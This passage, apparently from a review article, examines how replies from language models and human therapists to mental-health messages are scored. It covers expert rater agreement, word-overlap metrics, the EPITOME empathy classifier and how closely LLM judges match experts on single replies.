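For CounselBench, Li and colleagues took 100 questions on 20 topics from CounselChat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer anonymous questions. Each question had four answers of at most 250 words: one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the most upvoted therapist answer. The therapists wrote their answers before 2022 as forum posts for strangers, so the scores for those answers are weak evidence about therapy.

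The team recruited 100 professionals through the freelance platform Upwork and checked their credentials. Each professional scored all four answers to each of five questions, and five people scored each answer, for a total of 2,000 evaluations. The raters did not know who had written the answers, or that any came from a model. They had to explain several of their ratings and copy out the sentences they based them on. The median rater took 82 minutes, or about four minutes per answer. This was several times longer than the experts in the MentalBench study spent per answer.

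| Source | Overall (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Specificity (1–5) | Factual consistency (1–4) | Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | Flagged for medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 4.63 | 3.70 | 1.36 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 3.46 | 3.53 | 1.78 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 1.64 | 8% |
| Forum therapists | 2.60 | 2.72 | 3.29 | 2.92 | 2.56 | 17% |

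Alpha was 0.82 for overall quality, 0.83 for empathy, 0.82 for specificity, 0.75 for factual consistency and 0.72 for toxicity. Li and colleagues did not calculate it for medical advice, which has yes-or-no answers.

Other results from the same raters suggest less agreement. At least one professional marked roughly 450 sentences as medical advice, but a second professional marked only 61 of these, or about one in seven. For toxic sentences, the share was about one in four. Professionals may well agree that one answer is better than another without agreeing on which sentence is at fault. Empathy scores also differed by experience. On 64 answers scored by people from each of four experience bands, those with one to three years of practice gave an average of 3.58 and those with more than ten years gave 2.97.

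### Why the two studies differ

It is unclear exactly what the CounselBench alphas measure. The paper describes them only as ordinal and as a mean over questions, and its appendix adds no detail. CounselBench probably calculated alpha for each question, from five raters' scores for four answers, and averaged the 100 results. An alpha based on four answers is unstable, and it is undefined if all five raters give all four answers the same score. That could easily happen with toxicity, and the paper doesn't explain how such cases were handled. CounselBench may instead have averaged scores over questions before calculating alpha. Disagreements about single answers would then partly cancel out, and the 0.83 would mainly reflect agreement about the four sources.

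How much the replies vary in quality is another likely cause, since the same scoring errors lower a coefficient more when the replies are similar. Suppose two clinicians score six replies of mixed quality and six good ones. If in each set they agree exactly on four replies and differ by one point on the other two, once in each direction, the coefficient will be lower for the good replies.

| Reply | Mixed set, clinician 1 | Mixed set, clinician 2 | Good set, clinician 1 | Good set, clinician 2 |
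|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The error term, MSE, is 0.2 in both sets. The spread between replies, MSR, is 4.2 in the mixed set and 0.4 in the good one. The consistency ICC for the same two clinicians is therefore (4.2 − 0.2) / (4.2 + 0.2) = 0.91 in the mixed set, usually labelled excellent agreement, and (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.33 in the good one, usually labelled poor.

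In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored the "recognition stage" that each model had reached on each day as a user's delusions grew worse. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.76 across all models. Alpha was negative for four models that never left the first stage, although the raters agreed on those models more than on any others.

CounselBench resembles the mixed set because its sources differ by 1.7 points in average overall quality. The weakest are human posts of uneven quality. Jafari and colleagues used only replies from capable models, and the psychiatrists' averages on most factors lie between 3.5 and 4.5. Their scores typically deviated by about half a point, a modest amount on a five-point scale, so the replies' similar quality probably explains some of the low reliability. It cannot explain the gaps between Experts A and C of 1.69 points on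 boundaries and 1.24 on empathy.

Panel size also matters. In a panel of three, an unusual rater such as Expert C is in two of the three pairs for every reply. In a CounselBench panel of five, such a rater would be in four of the ten pairs, and for only five of the 100 questions.

The raters and their instructions also differed. The CounselBench professionals were mostly counsellors and social workers, with one psychiatrist, and their scale used short everyday labels such as "some empathy" and "good empathy". Jafari and colleagues gave psychiatrists longer descriptions that often combined several conditions. A third of the messages in that study described severe problems. Nobody can yet say how much each difference contributes. Both teams have released their ratings, so the next step is to calculate the same coefficient in the same way on both datasets.

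### Scores near the ceiling

Replies of similar quality are now common in this research. *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, January 2026) reported expert scores for 4,500 replies from nine models to 500 messages. It used the same models and instructions as MentalBench. Two of the paper's co-authors with psychiatric training scored the replies without knowing which model had written each one. Safety averaged 4.89 out of 5, and interpretation, roughly how well a reply conveys understanding, averaged 4.85. Average scores were lower for informativeness (4.11), helpfulness (4.06), empathy (4.03) and guidance (3.80).

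With averages this high, a judge can look accurate without reading the replies. If it gave every reply a 5, it would miss the experts' safety scores by only 0.11 points on average, but their guidance scores by 1.20. Low error on safety is weak evidence that a judge can recognise an unsafe reply. The experts also had trouble separating the best replies, and named a favourite in only 260 of the 500 conversations.

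The near-ceiling scores also affect the paper's main conclusion, that models are reliable on cognitive qualities and weaker on affective ones. The rubric lists interpretation as affective, but the discussion counts it as a cognitive strength. Under the rubric's grouping, the two averages are nearly equal, at 4.31 for affective qualities and 4.27 for cognitive ones. Empathy and guidance still score lower, but one belongs to each group.

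The main text gives no figure for agreement between the two experts. Badawi and colleagues' main text gives none for the three MentalBench experts either. The ICCs in that study compare judges with the experts' scores, so they cannot show how much the experts would have differed from one another.

### A stricter form for suicide risk

Experts can agree about suicide risk when the rating form requires less interpretation. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations in which some users were at risk of suicide. The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts, instead of choosing a number from 1 to 5. Their answers determined a category, from best practice to high potential for harm, on each of five dimensions. Three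 clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77.

All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that employs the researchers. They also trained together and received feedback between batches, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared in-house standard. The conversations varied widely in safety, which raises alpha, as in the mixed set above. Even so, the result suggests that clinicians' disagreement about suicide can be reduced.

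The clinicians differed on about a quarter of their ratings. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The scoring rule makes such disagreements likely because the most serious fault on a dimension decides its category. If two clinicians differ on just one of several items, their ratings can end up at opposite ends of the scale.

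### Average the ratings or keep them apart

Researchers usually deal with disagreement by averaging, which works well against random error. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from r, the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For empathy, r is 0.204 in the psychiatrists' scores, and the formula gives their 0.435 for three raters. If other psychiatrists disagreed as much as these three, reaching 0.75 would take 12 psychiatrists per reply for empathy and 32 for boundaries. A second panel of the same size would then produce much the same averages, but those averages could still be a poor guide to good support.

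In *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the study's first author, Kiana Jafari, argues that even 1,000 experts would not help, because averaging their scores steers a model towards "no one's ideal at all". The article also reports that her team polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, but it gives no figures for the split.

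On the boundaries factor, a 4 from Expert A and a 2 from Expert C average to 3, which in the rubric describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist saw the reply that way, so a developer who trained a model on the 3 would be training it on a judgment that neither of them made.

Jafari and colleagues would instead have experts state their outlook before they start rating, and keep the ratings from each outlook separate. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians whose outlook suits its work. Strong disagreement about a reply would be a reason to have a person review it. This approach is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which has to answer without knowing which outlook suits the next user.

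The evidence for fixed outlooks is limited so far. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the effect of an outlook can't be separated from personal habit. Each psychiatrist also scored each reply only once, so it is unknown whether they would give similar scores a month later. Scores are also hard to predict from outlook, since the safety-first psychiatrist gave the highest scores overall. A proper test would recruit several psychiatrists of each outlook and check whether they agree more with one another than with the rest.

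Averaging experts' ratings is reasonable for ranking systems when every expert scores every system, because a strict expert lowers all the averages equally. It is much harder to defend when the score is used to decide whether one reply is safe enough to send, because a 3 that averages a 5 and a 1 needs different treatment from a 3 on which everyone agrees. Publishing the individual ratings alongside the average takes almost no extra work and lets readers tell these cases apart.

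Averaging experts' scores also makes an LLM judge look better than it would against individual experts. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored 60 replies. Their agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.80 on how far a reply soothes the user, 0.69 on reframing and 0.40 on endorsing. On endorsing, two LLM judges each scored at least 0.63 against the experts' average. The paper warns against concluding that the judges outperformed the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's noise. If two experts correlate at 0.40 because of independent noise, a third who is just as noisy would correlate at 0.48 with their average. This explains only part of the judges' lead, and the interval around the experts' 0.40 is too wide (0.04 to 0.64) to tell whether the rest is real. A fairer comparison would measure the judge against each expert separately, as the experts are measured against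 each other.

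## Word overlap and trained empathy classifiers

Before researchers could use language models to score replies, they counted the words each reply shared with one written by a person. Later they trained small models on labelled replies. Both methods take little compute and give the same text the same score every time.

### Counting shared words

Researchers at IBM published BLEU in 2002 to score machine translation, and ROUGE followed in 2004 for summaries. Both compare a new text with a reference, which in this field is a human reply to the same message. BLEU is based on the shares of the new reply's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The simplest form of ROUGE is the share of the reference's words that occur in the new reply.

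With runs of no more than two words, the formula is:

BLEU = brevity penalty × √(p₁ × p₂)

Here p₁ is the share of the reply's single words that are found in the reference, and p₂ is the same share for word pairs. The brevity penalty is 1 unless the reply is shorter than the reference, in which case it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is that of the reply.

Suppose someone writes, "My dog died on Friday and I keep crying at work." The reference reply is "I am so sorry about your dog. It is normal to cry at work."

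| New reply | Words shared | Word pairs shared | BLEU | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Losing a companion like that hurts. Could you take tomorrow off to grieve?" | 1 of 13 | 0 of 12 | 0 | 0.07 |
| "It is not normal to cry at work about your dog." | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The kind reply shares only the word "to" with the reference. The cruel reply has only one word that isn't in the reference, "not", though BLEU penalizes it for being three words shorter than the reference. The usual version of BLEU, which compares runs of up to four words, would still give the cruel reply 0.39.

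Tahir, Shah and Abu-Khalaf (2023), in *Artificial Empathy Classification*, list several empathetic dialogue systems from 2018 to 2021 whose developers reported BLEU, and one from 2022 scored with ROUGE. They argue that such measures fail for empathy because the intensity of feeling matters more than the grammar. But a cruel reply can be as grammatical as a kind one. The main problem is that a message about a dog's death has countless good answers and the reference reply is only one of them, whereas a sentence has a limited number of good translations.

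The two scores are now rarely used to measure empathy. They still appear in papers that train a dialogue model on human conversations, where every message comes with a reply to compare against. A high score means that the model's replies resemble those written by the people in the dataset.

Human ratings are an imperfect replacement for word-overlap scores. *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 21 systems and found that studies tend to rely on a single empathy score that other researchers can't reproduce. A trained classifier avoids that problem and needs no reference reply.

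### How the EPITOME classifier works

Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier on their 10,143 labelled post-and-reply pairs from Reddit and TalkLife, a peer support platform. Crowdworkers had scored the three mechanisms (emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations) and highlighted the words that justified each label. Their average pairwise agreement was 0.69, measured by Cohen's kappa (the unweighted form).

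The classifier scores a reply in four steps:

1. One encoder processes the post and a second processes the reply. An encoder is a network that turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers representing its meaning in context. Both encoders start from RoBERTa, a general language model. Sharma and colleagues trained them further on millions of TalkLife posts and replies by hiding words and having the encoders predict them.
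2. An attention layer adds information from the post to the reply. For each token in the reply, it weights the post's tokens by relevance and adds their weighted sum to the token's own numbers. With R for the encoded reply and S for the encoded post, the result is R + softmax(RSᵀ/√768)S, where 768 is the number of values per token.
3. An output layer uses the numbers for a marker at the start of the reply to choose level 0, 1 or 2.
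4. A second output layer marks which words in the reply justify that level.

Training penalises wrong levels at full weight and wrong highlights at half weight. Each of the three mechanisms has its own copy of this network, so a reply gets three scores.

These results are percentages for TalkLife replies held back from training. For each of the three levels, an F1 score combines the share of the classifier's assignments that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three scores.

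| Mechanism | Accuracy | Accuracy if every answer were 0 | Accuracy without the post | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 79.9 | 52.3 | 79.4 | 74.3 |
| Interpretations | 87.5 | 79.3 | 86.0 | 67.5 |
| Explorations | 86.9 | 73.4 | 86.2 | 73.5 |

Accuracy is highest for interpretations, but their macro-F1 is the lowest of the categories. Most replies contain no interpretation, so a program that always output 0 would be right 79% of the time.

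Some outside evidence suggests that the scores are meaningful. Sharma and colleagues ran the classifier on 235,000 TalkLife exchanges and found that replies with strong empathy got 45% more likes from the people who had asked for support than replies with none. Those people were also 79% more likely to start following a supporter after a reply that scored at least 1 in total. However, replies with strong exploration got 44% fewer likes and 47% more replies than those with no exploration, presumably because people answer a question instead of liking it. These are all correlations, and a like is a crude sign that a reply helped.

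### What the classifier misses

Long replies are one problem. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) used the Reddit pairs to retrain a version of the classifier that cuts off text after 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. That probably matters little for short forum replies, but a CounselBench answer can run to 250 words, and the classifier would score only about the first fifth. An answer that opened with sympathy and ended with dangerous advice would get the same score as one that had the same opening and ended well.

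The classifier also makes little use of the post. Removing the post from training lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points in the table above. *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2023) presents a much simpler model that never receives the post. It compares each sentence of a reply with phrases that crowdworkers had highlighted, and predicts the level from the closest matches. On the Reddit data, it was more accurate than the original classifier for all three mechanisms, although its macro-F1 was clearly lower for emotional reactions and explorations.

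Lee and colleagues then inserted stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "What happened?" into replies from 1,000 casual chats and 1,000 technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. The EPITOME classifier found emotional reactions in 997 of the altered chats and 992 of the altered Ubuntu conversations. It found explorations in 969 and 994, and interpretations in 695 and 444. The interpretation counts rose to 990 and 989 when the inserted phrase was always "I feel the same way". Lee and colleagues assumed that none of these replies was empathic. A human rater might have given a few of them a 1, but would be unlikely to do so for 99% of them.

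Jisun found the same weakness by replacing every post with an identical placeholder. At least on emotional reactions, the classifier still separated three language models' replies to emotional prompts from their replies to neutral ones almost exactly as well as before. The training data may explain this. Sharma and colleagues had filtered out posts unrelated to mental health, so nearly every post involved some distress, and the classifier could learn to score sympathy regardless of whether the post called for it.

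Even a classifier that used the post fully would not learn from these labels whether an inference about the person is true. The crowdworkers had to judge whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings, and their form listed "conjectures or speculations" as one way of doing so, but they did not have to judge whether the conjecture was right. "This must be terrifying" therefore counts as a strong interpretation even if the person is numb. The interpretation score is also coarse. Jisun's version gave none of 617 test replies a 1.

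These gaps matter if people write to raise the score. In a small trial by Sharma and colleagues, three computer science students rewrote low-scoring replies with automatic feedback that suggested wording such as "This must be terrible". The average total score rose from 0.8 to 3.0. Some of the rewritten replies sound kinder, but inserting a stock phrase would also have raised the score, and the paper doesn't report whether readers preferred the new versions.

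### Moving between definitions of empathy

Developers often use a classifier trained on one kind of text to score another, which assumes that "empathy" means much the same in both. That assumption may not hold, because some of the studies reviewed in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (2022) never define empathy, and others use the word interchangeably with sympathy.

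Lahnala and colleagues, who also wrote that review, tested the assumption in the *Muddy Waters* experiments described earlier, which covered all 306 ordered pairs of 18 tasks from nine datasets. For each pair, they added a small set of layers, called an adapter, to a RoBERTa model and trained only those layers on the first task. Then they stacked a second adapter on top, trained it on the second task, and compared the result with a model trained on the second task alone.

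Training a model on another task first rarely improved its scores significantly, and significant losses were much more common. None of the three EPITOME tasks improved significantly. For interpretations, the F1 score was 0.63 when the model trained on that task alone and between 0.55 and 0.61 when it trained on one of the other 17 tasks first. Two of those 17, emotional reactions and explorations, are also EPITOME tasks labelled on the same replies, and training on either one first lowered the score to 0.56. For a dataset of condolence messages, the correlation with human ratings was 0.43 without earlier training and ranged from 0.25 to 0.49 with it, depending on the first task.

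Two of the researchers had also rated how detailed each task's definition of empathy was and how directly its labels followed from the definition. Differences in these ratings predicted the gains and losses better than dataset size or text similarity did. This supports the idea that definitions matter, but the evidence is indirect. The raters belonged to the research team, and stacking adapters may itself reduce accuracy somewhat, regardless of the definitions.

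The study is also a lenient test, because Lahnala and colleagues trained every model on the new labels before scoring it. A developer who runs an existing classifier unchanged on a new kind of reply skips that step, and the study doesn't measure how much worse the scores would then be.

### A trained classifier against general judges

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), a paper mainly about training models to be warmer, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues compared a newer classifier with general LLM judges. They built the classifier by training DeBERTa, an encoder similar to RoBERTa, on about 45,000 texts from several empathy datasets, including news essays, chats and dialogues. It gives a probability to each of five levels, from 0 to 4, and averages the levels, weighted by those probabilities, to produce a continuous score. Pooling the datasets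 made the training data more varied but also mixed different definitions of empathy.

To test it, the team built a benchmark of about 1,000 cases. Some are everyday problems, such as grief, burnout and money worries, and others are factual questions with a known answer. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathic and a non-empathic reply with similar content. The team matched their lengths and toned down formulaic apologies. GPT-4o-mini wrote an additional short, neutral reply. Three to five people rated each reply for empathy from 1 to 5, and no one rated two replies to the same question. In each pair, the reply with the higher median rating counted as more empathic.

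An empathic reply can differ very little from a non-empathic one. In one case, a person has packed all their forks before eating a takeaway. The empathic reply first expresses understanding of "how frustrating it is", while the non-empathic one begins "These things happen to everyone". Both then suggest using chopsticks or asking a neighbour.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that each evaluator ranked in the same order as humans did. Small-gap pairs compare the empathic reply with the non-empathic reply of similar length, while large-gap pairs compare the empathic reply with the short neutral one.

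| Pairs | Trained classifier | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap, everyday | 53.5 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| Small gap, factual | 75.0 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| Small gap, all | 60.7 | 59.7 | 57.2 |
| Large gap, all | 90.7 | 99.7 | 98.7 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that general judges recognise large differences but are less reliable on subtle ones, which a classifier trained specifically for empathy can distinguish better. The first claim is well supported, but the evidence for the second is weak. The percentages are consistent with 300 scored pairs, which would put the classifier ahead of Gemini by only three pairs, with a margin of error on each figure of about five and a half points either way. The lead also comes entirely from the factual questions. On everyday problems, which are closer to mental health support, Gemini was slightly ahead and all three were near 50%.

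The scoring rule probably favoured the classifier as well. It counted near-ties as disagreements, and the two judges scored in whole numbers from 1 to 5, so they could easily give two similar replies the same score, while the classifier's continuous scores would rarely tie. Asking the judges to choose between the replies would have been a fairer test. Both judges were also older models by October 2026.

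The large-gap results have a different weakness. Those pairs were not matched for length, so an evaluator that simply preferred the longer reply would probably have done very well on them.

The classifier's scores correlated with the human labels at 0.82 on the validation texts, but it agreed with people on only 53.5% of the everyday pairs. The validation texts ranged from cold to very warm, which made them easier to tell apart. A developer choosing between two competent replies to the same message faces the harder task, and the 0.82 correlation doesn't show much about how well the classifier does it.

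## How closely LLM judges follow experts on single replies

An LLM judge is easier to set up than an empathy classifier, but its scores still have to match those of experts. Of the two largest comparisons, one found that a judge agreed with experts about as closely as experts agree with each other, while the other found that judges ranked systems well but scored single replies poorly.

### Building a judge

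A judge's prompt is usually a template containing the rubric, any examples and the required format. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, list four kinds of output: a score, a yes-or-no answer, a choice between two texts and a selection from a list. They warn that small changes to the prompt can change the result.

Badawi and colleagues' judge prompt contains the whole rubric, with one line for each of the five levels of all seven qualities. The judge returns seven scores, an overall score and a one-sentence explanation in a fixed, machine-readable format. Because it gives all the scores in one answer, a reply's warmth may also raise its safety score.

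Kumar and colleagues asked the model for one score at a time. Their prompt instructs the model to act as an expert in empathic communication and gives it seven short lessons, on topics such as validating feelings before solving problems. Each lesson shows a flawed reply and a better one. The prompt then provides three examples with expert scores, the conversation to judge, and the question with its scale. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero.

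Having the judge reason before scoring had mixed results. Across the 21 questions in the study's supplement, reasoning raised the median kappa with experts from 0.40 to 0.47 for GPT-4o and from 0.52 to 0.57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it lowered the median from 0.53 to 0.48.

A judge that compares two replies also needs an option for ties. *From Generation to Collaboration* (Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues, 2026) added the option "equally empathetic" to an existing judge of medical messages. The judge's agreement with three patients was 0.57 using one model and 0.55 using another, compared with 0.23 in an earlier study that forced a choice. The two studies used different raters, so the tie option may explain only part of the gain.

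Repeating a test guards against an unusual score. In *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, GPT-5.5 scored 6 for crisis detection in a single run but averaged 9.4 over five. Using a panel of different models guards against the biases of any one model, but it can't remove errors they share, such as leniency about empathy.

### A judge of human replies

Kumar and colleagues report the favourable result in a 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Three experts scored 50 conversations under each of four frameworks: EPITOME, Perceived Empathy, Lend an Ear and Empathetic Dialogues. Empathetic Dialogues measures whether the replies showed an understanding of the person's feelings, stayed on topic and were easy to read.

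Across all 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, and only 0.33 between crowdworkers and the experts. In two of the datasets, EPITOME and Perceived Empathy, each item is one message and one reply. On those two alone, the medians for expert pairs and for Gemini with the experts were again about 0.6. The table shows some of the individual questions.

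| Question | Two experts (median pair) | Judge and experts | Crowdworkers and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Emotional support | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Feeling cared for | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Empathy (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

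The judge generally did well where the experts agreed. Across the 21 questions, its kappas correlated with the experts' kappas at 0.67, while the crowdworkers' correlated at only 0.17. Questions and advice are easy for everyone to spot because they are visible in the text. Dismissing emotions is the clear exception. The experts agreed moderately about it, but none of the three models in the supplement, with or without reasoning, reached a kappa above 0.14.

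Kumar and colleagues compared the judge with the median of three experts' scores, which raises its measured agreement much as averaging does, so the 0.60 doesn't mean that the judge beat the experts. If kappa behaved like a correlation and the median like a mean, a fourth expert as noisy as the other three would score about 0.58 × √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.58)) = 0.68 on the same comparison. By this rough standard, the judge does slightly worse than an expert. The supplement also reports a lower median for Gemini 2.5 Pro with scored examples, 0.53, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

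The comparison with crowdworkers was also uneven, because the judge had the lessons and scored examples while most crowdworkers had little more than the questions. All three experts are co-authors of the study, and one of them trained with another. The judge has therefore been taught to match a small group of people who share much of their outlook. Another panel might score differently, as the three psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries show.

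The largest gap in this evidence for anyone scoring chatbots is that every supporter was human. The Perceived Empathy dataset included replies from Bing Chat, but Kumar and colleagues filtered them out, so it is an assumption that the result carries over to generated replies. People's replies range from curt to skilful, while generated ones tend to be fluent and to validate the person's feelings, and the similarity among generated replies lowers kappa. The models showed signs of leniency even with human replies, as their scores typically fell between those of the experts and the more generous crowdworkers.

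The smaller test in *What Users Cannot See* did use support replies written by language models. Its two judges, Claude and Qwen, reached kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the experts across all three qualities. This is encouraging, though on soothing neither judge agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

### Four judges and ten replies to each message

MentalAlign-70k is the part of the MentalBench project that tests judges on generated replies. Badawi and colleagues had the experts and four judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini) score the nine models' replies to 1,000 messages, along with the original counselling reply to each message. Each judge gave 70,000 scores.

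For each judge, the analysis leaves out one related model to limit self-preference, so nine sources remain. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the four judges. The two ICCs compare the sources' average scores, and leniency is the judge's mean score minus the experts'.

| Quality | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
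| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |

For empathy, the judges ranked the sources in roughly the same order as the experts but scored them well over half a point too high. They matched the experts more closely on guidance and informativeness, in both ranking and score level. Agreement on relevance and safety looks poor, but it depends heavily on the judge. Claude's absolute agreement was 0.74 for relevance and 0.60 for safety, while no other judge got above 0.28 on either.

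Badawi and colleagues also label each result as good, moderate or poor reliability. The labels depend only on the width of the confidence interval, and the cut-offs (0.355 and 0.560) divide the study's own 28 intervals into thirds. About a third of the results would therefore have been labelled "good" even if every judge had done badly. Claude's consistency of 0.91 on empathy and GPT-4o's 0.53 on relevance are both labelled "moderate". The paper describes a high ICC with a narrow interval as suitable for clinical use, which is far more than a comparison of nine averages can establish.

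One of the nine averages also accounts for much of the agreement between judges and experts. Badawi and colleagues describe all nine sources as models, but the experts' published means are consistent only if one source is the original counselling reply, with an average empathy score of about 2.8. The lowest model average is 3.62, so a judge can match the experts much more closely just by rating the counselling replies lowest for empathy.

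Recalculated from the published averages without the counselling reply, consistency is about 0.76 for Claude and about 0.6 for the other three judges. These figures are rough because some of the appendix tables do not quite match each other, but they are probably still a better guide for a developer comparing chatbots.

### From system averages to single replies

The study's appendix has the figures needed to look past the system averages to single replies, though the paper makes little use of them.

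When the four LLM judges scored single replies for empathy, their mean squared error was between 1.12 and 1.39. Taking the square root gives a typical error of 1.06 to 1.18 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Giving every reply the experts' average score would produce a typical error of 0.98 points, so all four judges did worse than this baseline on this measure.

Leniency is part of the reason, and the rest can be separated from it. If *b* is the leniency, *s*ₑ and *s*ⱼ are the standard deviations of the experts' and the judge's scores, and *r* is the correlation between them, then:

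mean squared error = *b*² + *s*ₑ² + *s*ⱼ² − 2 × *r* × *s*ₑ × *s*ⱼ

For Claude on empathy, the error is 1.181 and the leniency 0.641. Subtracting the leniency from every score removes 0.641² = 0.411 and leaves 0.770, a typical miss of 0.88. The standard deviations are 0.979 for the experts and 0.720 for Claude, so *r* comes to 0.50. The same calculation for all four judges gives these ranges:

| Quality | Typical miss | Typical miss without leniency | Miss if every reply got the experts' average | Correlation on single replies |
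|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.96 to 1.23 | 0.93 to 1.06 | 1.06 to 1.08 | 0.53 to 0.61 |
| Informativeness | 0.91 to 1.02 | 0.86 to 1.01 | 1.04 to 1.05 | 0.54 to 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.79 to 1.00 | 0.85 to 0.86 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| Safety | 0.67 to 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.71 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.36 to 0.52 |
| Empathy | 1.06 to 1.18 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.47 to 0.50 |

Agreement with experts varies much less across the qualities on single replies than in the comparison of averages. Guidance has a consistency of up to 0.95 for ranking systems, but its correlation on single replies is about 0.6. Safety is not far behind empathy, even though some judges had low ICCs for it. Those ICCs were low largely because the systems' average safety scores hardly differ.

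If the scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that the judge and the experts agree on which of two randomly drawn replies is more empathic about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. The judge's scores are informative, but not enough to decide what a distressed person gets to read.

Some of the misses are surely due to the experts' own errors, and without knowing how well the experts agreed with one another, nobody can say how close a perfect judge could have come. But other research suggests that the result is typical. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between judges and experts of 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. Open-ended counselling was among the tasks at the low end, and GPT-4o reached 0.48 in one counselling study.

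### Whether subtracting the leniency helps

Badawi and colleagues argue that a constant bias is easy to correct. If a judge scores every source exactly 0.8 points too high, for example, subtracting 0.8 makes its scores perfect. Real leniency is less uniform, especially near the top of the scale. The experts' average empathy scores were 4.60 for GPT-4o's replies and 4.16 for those of DeepSeek-LLaMA, a small open model. Claude gave them 4.98 and 4.90. Subtracting Claude's overall leniency of 0.64 brings these averages to 4.34 and 4.26, which is about the right level. But the gap between them is still 0.08, compared with the experts' 0.44, because subtracting the same amount from both scores doesn't change the difference.

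Subtraction can't improve a ranking either, because it shifts every system's score by the same amount. On single replies, it takes the judges from worse than the constant guess to slightly better. A correction that also stretched or shrank the scale would add little, leaving a typical error of about 0.85 for empathy.

A judge's leniency can also depend on who wrote the reply. In *Mind Companion*, Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026) built a therapy avatar and compared GPT-5.2's replies with what human therapists had said at the same points in real sessions. Eleven mental health professionals, one of them a graduate student, rated ten pairs of replies from 1 to 7 without knowing the source. The judge, o3-mini, scored the same pairs.

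| Quality | GPT-5.2, experts | GPT-5.2, judge | Therapist, experts | Therapist, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 5.45 | 6.60 | 3.91 | 4.20 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 5.23 | 6.50 | 3.49 | 4.40 |
| Collaboration | 5.41 | 6.50 | 3.28 | 3.90 |
| Absence of counterproductive elements | 5.10 | 7.00 | 3.38 | 5.40 |
| Overall | 5.30 | 6.65 | 3.52 | 4.47 |

The judge inflated every average but always kept GPT-5.2 ahead, as the experts did. On understanding, it overrated GPT-5.2 by 1.15 points and the therapists by only 0.29, which widened GPT-5.2's lead from 1.54 points to 2.40. Subtracting the same number from both scores wouldn't correct that. Claude's scores in MentalAlign-70k narrowed a gap between systems instead, so a correction worked out on one set of replies can't be assumed to suit another.

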